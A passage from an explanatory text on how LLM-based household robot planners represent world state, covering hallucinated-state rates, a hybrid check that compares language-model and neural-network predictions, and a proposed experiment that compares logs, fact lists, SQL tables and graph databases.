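The success rates show that thousands of true facts about objects may not be enough for a workable plan. In the example house, a complete scene graph could record where a kettle is without recording that someone must fill it before switching it on. The rates don't measure how many invented steps the entity graph caused, because an agent can also fail by running out of time.

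### A learned check on imagined states

An agent can also mispredict the effects of its own actions. It may expect a door to be open after trying the handle, and plan its next moves on that basis. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, measure such mistakes with a hallucinated-state rate, the share of an agent's predicted states that are wrong. If the agent predicts the state of all nine nodes in the example house and gets one wrong, the rate is 1/9, or about 11%.

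Their system, HYBRID-WM, pairs the language model with a small neural network that has learned from recorded actions how the environment changes. Before each action, both predict the result. The system compares A, the set of nodes that the language model expects to change, with B, the set that the small network expects to change:

```
agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

Suppose the robot is about to open cabinet C1. The language model predicts that C1 will be open afterwards and M2 will be in the gripper, while the network predicts that only C1 will change. The predictions match on one of two nodes, so the agreement score is 0.5. If agreement is low, the language model receives the network's prediction and can revise its own or choose another action. If agreement is moderate, the system treats the action as riskier.

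In tests with GPT-4o-mini on four kinds of planning problem, such as ordering the steps of a workflow and recovering from failures, the hallucinated-state rate fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, while token use rose by about 20%. Task success was 100% with and without the network, so success rates alone would not have shown the benefit. The overall figures cover only completed episodes, which may inflate the success rate. In a separate live test on one of the four benchmarks, success rose from 75.5% to 79.5% and the hallucinated-state rate fell from 17.1% to 1.4%.

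The improvement was much smaller when the agent had to navigate a large graph of general facts. The rate of wrong predictions fell from 88.8% to 79.7%, and the task success rate rose from 83.3% to 87.2%. Evidently, an agent can finish most of its tasks even when most of its predictions are wrong, as long as it sees the real state after each action.

Both versions worked on the same graph-structured problems, so the gain comes from the second prediction and the chance to revise. The network also learned from error-free examples, which wouldn't be available in a real house. The measure covers only the states of known nodes, such as "pending" or "completed", and doesn't count invented objects or real objects in the wrong place.

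### An experiment that would isolate the graph

HEAL and SayPlan count invented objects, and GraphMind measures errors in the map, but most other studies report task success instead. The error counts can be very small. An experiment would need about 1,070 plans per version to detect a drop like SayPlan's, from 10% to 6.7%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding the effect.

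The comparisons also tend to change several things at once or keep the graph constant. GAVEL's baselines all received the same graph, and L3M+P's full-graph variant still used a graph. In the Cypher study, querying only matched the full-context baseline on instructions about the small graph, so the benefit of querying depends on the size of the environment.

A better experiment would give every version the same model, the same observations and the same time to plan, and change one thing at a time:

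| Version | World state | How the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Log of all events | Reads it in the context window |
| B | List of current facts | Reads it in the context window |
| C | The same facts in a relational table | Writes SQL queries |
| D | The same facts in a graph database | Writes Cypher queries |

Ordinary code would write the same updates to B, C and D, so all three would hold the same facts. The difference between A and B would then show the value of keeping a current state, and the difference between B and C the value of querying it. Only the difference between C and D would be due to the graph. Both databases would need the same functions for distances and routes. Otherwise, a graph with route search would beat a table without it because of the search rather than the graph structure.

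The researchers would run each version with and without an existence check. They would have to count errors in both the first draft of each plan and the accepted one, because the check removes most invented names by design. They would record hallucinated objects, each kind of spatial error, and missing steps separately.

The requests should include objects that don't exist, objects that have moved, and goals several rooms away. At least half should be ordinary requests that the robot can carry out, so that needless refusals lower its score. The homes should range from ten objects to several thousand. If a graph has an advantage over a table, it should be largest in big buildings and on questions about routes and containment, where the SQL queries are longest and the model is most likely to get them wrong.

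A second round could let each system write its own updates from camera images and speech. That would measure how hard each store is to maintain, including how often it records the same mug in two places.
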